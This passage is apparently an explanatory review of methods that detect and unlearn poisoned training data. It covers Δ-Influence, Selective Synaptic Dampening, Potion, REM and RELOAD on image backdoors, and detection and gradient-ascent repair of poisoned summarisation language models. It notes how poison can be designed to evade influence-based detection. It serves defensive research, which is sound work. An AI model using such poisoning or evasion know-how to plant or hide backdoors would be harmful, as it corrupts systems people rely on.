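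Li and colleagues found that removing the training examples with the most influence on a wrong answer would catch few of the poisoned pictures and discard many clean ones, even when influence is calculated with EK-FAC. Clean pictures can also support a wrong answer. If a network classifies a truck as an airplane, for example, the real airplanes in its training set may have contributed.

Δ-Influence measures how much each example's influence changes when the developer breaks the connection between the trigger and the wrong answer:

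1. Calculate each training example's influence on the wrong answer.
2. Give the test picture a random new label and blur, rotate or recolour it.
3. Calculate the influences again and subtract the original values.
4. Repeat with other labels and alterations.
5. Flag the training examples whose influence falls sharply in all but a few of these trials.
6. Unlearn the flagged examples, for instance by retraining without them.

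Suppose a poisoned picture strongly supports the answer "airplane", with a score of 5. If the developer changes the test label to "frog", the picture counts against the new label, and its score might fall to −3. The score of an unrelated clean picture might change only from 0.2 to 0.1. In one CIFAR-100 test, the scores of all 125 poisoned pictures fell consistently. The scores of the 49,875 clean pictures showed no clear trend, though some also fell sharply.

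The repeated trials are meant to rule out false positives. Wrongly flagging just 1% of the clean pictures would add 499 to the list, and only a fifth of the flagged pictures would be poisoned. If a clean picture had a 30% chance of failing each trial and had to fail ten in a row to be flagged, the expected number of false positives would be 0.3. This assumes the trials are independent, but they all use the same test picture, so the real number would probably be higher.

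Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence on ResNet-18 with three attacks. One puts a small patch in the corner of an image, and another spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, alters images imperceptibly and leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels would not reveal it. They poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100, or 350 for the patch. They report that Δ-Influence led to the best repair in every setting, compared with five other detection methods.

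The harm from false positives depended on the unlearning method. SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the poison when the flagged set was reasonably accurate, but the model lost much more accuracy when the set included many clean pictures. Retraining and fine-tuning tolerated these mistakes and gave the best results, probably because training without a few hundred clean pictures out of 50,000 does little harm, whereas SCRUB pushes the network away from the correct answers on them.

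Retraining is therefore a good repair method if the developer can first find nearly all of the poison. But tracing one wrong answer finds only the poison that caused it, so the developer could miss a second trigger. Li and colleagues also chose their detection thresholds by balancing correct detections against false positives on a validation set. To do the same, a developer would need some examples already known to be clean or poisoned.

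### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup introduced in 2023, shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data, without any further training.

The developer first estimates each weight's importance to a dataset from the average squared gradient, the diagonal approximation described earlier. Let $I_{F,i}$ be the importance of weight $w_i$ to the forget set and $I_{R,i}$ its importance to the retain set. The developer chooses a threshold $a$ and a strength $b$, then sets

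$$w_i'=\begin{cases}\min\left(\dfrac{b\,I_{R,i}}{I_{F,i}},\,1\right)w_i & \text{if } I_{F,i}>a\,I_{R,i},\\[2mm] w_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $a=10$ and $b=1$, a weight that is 100 times as important to the forget set shrinks to a hundredth of its size, while one that is three times as important stays the same.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) explain in *Potion* that the poison left in the retain set does little to protect the weights behind the backdoor, because importance is averaged over the whole set. If 500 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned and the developer has found 50, the other 450 make up 0.9% of the retain set. A weight that matters only for triggered pictures, and equally for all of them, is then about 111 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set. If 10% of the data were corrupted and the developer had again found a tenth of it, the ratio would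 be 11. SSD can therefore work with contaminated retained data, but only if the contamination is rare.

In Goel and colleagues' experiments, SSD removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. Once the weights connecting the white pixels to "airplane" are small enough, the network can classify a truck picture containing those pixels by the truck's other features, which it learned from thousands of clean pictures. SSD also worked on the medical scans with little of the poison identified.

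The repair made the network less accurate on everything else, though. These are the average changes in accuracy on unaffected pictures:

| Dataset | Backdoor | Swapped labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | −8.94 points | −1.63 points |
| CIFAR-100 | −3.25 points | −5.43 points |

The 8.94-point loss, from an original accuracy of 90.5%, is an average over all the identified fractions, not the result at 10%. Goel and colleagues found that this kind of accuracy depended little on the fraction.

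### Why SSD failed on swapped labels

SSD did nothing to correct the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few weights, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. To test this, they calculated the ratio of forget-set to retain-set importance for every weight. With the backdoor, a few weights had extreme ratios, as high as about 800, whereas no ratio reached 200 with swapped labels.

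This result fits the paper's explanation but doesn't prove it. In CIFAR-10, ten times as many images had swapped labels as had the trigger, which would lower the ratios even if the explanation were wrong. This imbalance can't be the whole reason SSD failed, because it also failed on CIFAR-100, where the two kinds of corruption were equally common.

A simpler explanation may be that the swapped labels kept the network from learning to tell the two classes apart correctly, so shrinking its weights could remove the bad rule but not restore a good one.

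SSD can also fail badly when the forget set has nothing distinctive about it. Newatia and colleagues used it to unlearn a random tenth of CIFAR-100, and accuracy on the retained images fell to about 1%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Different settings might have done less damage.

### Potion: reducing the damage

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup think that much of SSD's damage comes from errors in its importance estimates. SSD divides one estimate by another, so an error in a very small denominator can have a large effect. If a weight's importance is 0.005 to the forget set and 0.001 to the retain set, the ratio is 5. If the developer underestimates the second figure as 0.0001, the ratio becomes 50, and SSD may shrink a weight that the network needs.

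Potion therefore uses a different measure of importance, called XLF, which needs no labels. If $f(x_k)$ is the list of the network's outputs for example $k$, the importance of weight $w_i$ is

$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\lVert f(x_k)\rVert_2}{\partial w_i}\right|.$$

This is how quickly the length of the output changes with the weight. An earlier version of SSD used the square of the length, whose derivative is

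$$\frac{\partial\lVert f\rVert_2^2}{\partial w_i}=2\lVert f\rVert_2\frac{\partial\lVert f\rVert_2}{\partial w_i}.$$

The extra factor $\lVert f\rVert_2$ gives more importance to examples with larger outputs. If two examples have outputs of length 1 and 10 that change at the same rate, the squared version gives the second ten times as much importance. Removing the square produces fewer extreme values.

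Potion also searches for how aggressively to shrink the weights, by tracking how often the network still gives the attacker's label on the known poisoned examples. It then shrinks the weights somewhat more than those examples require, to allow for undiscovered ones, whose effect the developer can't measure. The search doesn't rely on validation accuracy, because a fall may only mean that the network has stopped reproducing wrong labels.

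The researchers tested Potion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the data poisoned. The forget set ranged from a single poisoned picture to all of them. Averaged over these tests, the results were:

| Method | Triggered pictures repaired | Loss of general accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retraining | 40.68% | not compared here |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68 points |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41 points |

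A picture counts as repaired in the first column only if the network assigns it to its true class, so avoiding the attacker's label isn't enough. In some settings, SSD lost as much as 20 points of general accuracy, which could make it unusable even though its average was much better. Potion also worked on other kinds of poison, a different network architecture and the full ImageNet dataset. But all these tests involved poison triggers, so they don't show that Potion can correct swapped labels.

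### REM: moving the corruption to new neurons

Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) is meant to work with a wider range of corruption. It adds new neurons to the network during unlearning, redirects the corrupted data to them, and then removes or deactivates them. The repair works fully only if the influence of the unidentified corrupted examples also ends up in those neurons.

The 2025 paper on REM tested methods on random errors and swapped labels as well as triggers, which is a harder test than a backdoor alone. Retraining averaged 44.1% in those tests, but this can't be compared directly with Potion's 93.72%, which was measured on new pictures containing a trigger.

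### Forget-set-free unlearning and the inheritance problem

Newatia and colleagues' method, RELOAD, was designed for privacy. Most unlearning methods need the forget set, so a company has to keep the data it has promised to delete until unlearning is finished. RELOAD instead stores the gradient of the total loss at the end of training. To recover the forget set's gradient, the developer subtracts the gradient of the retained data:

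$$\nabla L(F)=\nabla L(D)-\nabla L(R),$$

where $D$ is the original training set, $F$ the forget set and $R$ the retain set. The developer takes one step that raises the loss on the forget set, then resets some of the weights to new starting values. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the network on the retain set until it converges.

To choose which weights to reset, the developer calculates a "knowledge value" for each:

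$$K_i=\frac{|\nabla_i L(F)|+\epsilon}{|\nabla_i L(D)|+\epsilon}.$$

RELOAD resets the weights to which its formula assigns the lowest values, on the theory that a small gradient means the weight already fits the forget set well. This is almost the opposite of SSD, which treats large gradients as a sign of importance. A weight unrelated to the forget set can also have a small gradient, so the formula may reset it by mistake. However, Newatia and colleagues report that every component of the method is necessary.

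In ordinary unlearning, RELOAD can match retraining closely. When RELOAD removed a random tenth of CIFAR-100 from a network, the network's accuracy on the forgotten pictures differed from a retrained network's by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 16.5 points for simple fine-tuning. RELOAD took 12% as long as retraining. If it matched retraining just as closely when poison remained in the data, it would keep the backdoor, as retraining would.

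Newatia and colleagues report that RELOAD, used for corrective unlearning on CIFAR-10, achieved high accuracy on the affected data even when they had identified only ten of the 100 poisoned images.

This is surprising because RELOAD's final stage fine-tunes the model on the retain set. For a convex model, fine-tuning to convergence on that set produces the retrained model, whatever the earlier steps did. RELOAD therefore has no general way to remove the effect of corruption in the retained data.

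A neural network may stay free of the backdoor if training stops before it relearns the trigger. In an ordinary test on CIFAR-10, RELOAD's network classified 99.5% of the retain set correctly, which leaves about 230 mistakes among 45,000 pictures. Ninety unidentified poisoned pictures could be among such mistakes. This is more likely when fewer pictures are poisoned and fine-tuning is short. Fine-tuning for longer and checking whether the backdoor returns would show how much the result depends on stopping early.

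The experiments may also have given RELOAD extra information. Newatia and colleagues describe a version of the task in which the developer corrects the identified examples and puts them back in the retain set, and they say their corrective experiments recreate Goel and colleagues' settings with this change. The network can then learn from corrected examples, which the original task doesn't provide.

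How much a corrected example helps against a backdoor depends on what was corrected. A picture of a truck that still contains the trigger but is labeled "truck" contradicts the attacker's rule, while a picture with the trigger removed does not, because the rule applies only to pictures that contain it. The good results are therefore evidence that RELOAD can work when little poison remains, perhaps with the help of corrected examples, but they do not show that it can safely fine-tune on every contaminated retain set.

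### Detecting and unlearning bad summaries

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) combine detection with a direct change to the model. They work with language models fine-tuned to summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reverse a document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or portray a social group unfairly. The poisoning uses no trigger, so the model may misbehave on ordinary documents.

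The developer estimates how strongly each training example influences the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents, then selects the 20% with the greatest influence in either direction. Across the datasets, this group contained 87% to 89% of the poison. Selecting 10% would have caught 71% to 73%, while selecting half would have tripled the false positives.

The developer then checks the selected summaries with four tools suited to the suspected attacks. One compares the summary's sentiment with the document's, another looks for toxic content, a third checks facts, and the last compares how summaries describe different groups. The developer flags any example that fails at least one check. Between 85% and 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned.

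To repair the model, the developer uses gradient ascent to raise the loss on the flagged examples for at most 50 small steps. Every ten steps, the developer tests the model on another 500 clean documents and returns to the previous checkpoint if its word-overlap score against the reference summaries has fallen below 95% of the original. These limits matter because gradient ascent destroyed the image network in Pawelczyk and colleagues' poisoning tests.

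Repairing the model without training on the retain set avoids reinforcing the poison that detection missed. On average, the unwanted behaviour disappeared in 85.3% of cases, and word overlap fell by less than 0.6%. The repair took between a sixth and a quarter as much computation as full retraining. Against attackers who knew about the defence, recovery was still 78% to 82%.

But the detection rate can't be the same at every level of contamination. Thota and Nilizadeh tested datasets with up to half of their examples poisoned. When half are poisoned, the most influential 20% of examples can contain at most 40% of the poison. Their checks also look for particular kinds of harm, so a new kind could pass even if it had a large influence on the model. They measured recovery with similar automatic checks, so a problem the checks miss could count as repaired.

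When the developer has only the model, Thota and Nilizadeh test it by making small changes to the first few sentences of documents and counting how often the model then leaves those sentences out of its summaries. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to these changes as clean ones. The test can give a developer reason not to use a model, but it doesn't identify the bad examples or repair the model.

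### What a small trusted clean set would change

A trusted clean set consists of examples that the developer has checked carefully. It provides information, independent of the contaminated data, about the correct behaviour.

Even a small trusted set can be more useful than a much larger contaminated one. Suppose clean values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but 5% of the retained values are errors with a mean of 10. The mean of the retained data will be about 2.4, no matter how many values are retained. The mean of 100 trusted values will typically be only about 0.1 away from 2.

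A neural network usually needs far more than 100 examples to learn a task from scratch, but the developer can use the trusted set to adjust or test an existing network. If some cat and dog labels were swapped, trusted pictures of cats and dogs would supply the information that SSD lacked. The developer could fine-tune the network on them without also training it on the mislabelled pictures.

Ordinary clean pictures are less useful against a backdoor. They don't contain the trigger, so the network probably classifies them correctly already, and fine-tuning on them would change it little. A developer who knows the trigger can add it to trusted pictures and keep their correct labels. Fine-tuning on these would directly teach the network to ignore the trigger.

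Mixing the new pictures into the contaminated data would weaken this effect. If 450 poisoned pictures remain and the developer adds 50 correctly labelled trucks with the trigger, 90% of the triggered pictures are still labelled "airplane". The developer would do better to train on the trusted pictures alone or give them much more weight.

When no clean set exists, Thota and Nilizadeh propose treating the training examples with the least influence as clean. This is risky, because an attacker can design poison to have little influence, and the first influence estimates also need a reference set. An independently checked set avoids both problems. The developer should keep some of it out of the repair for testing, because a network can memorise 50 corrected pictures and still respond to the trigger in new ones.
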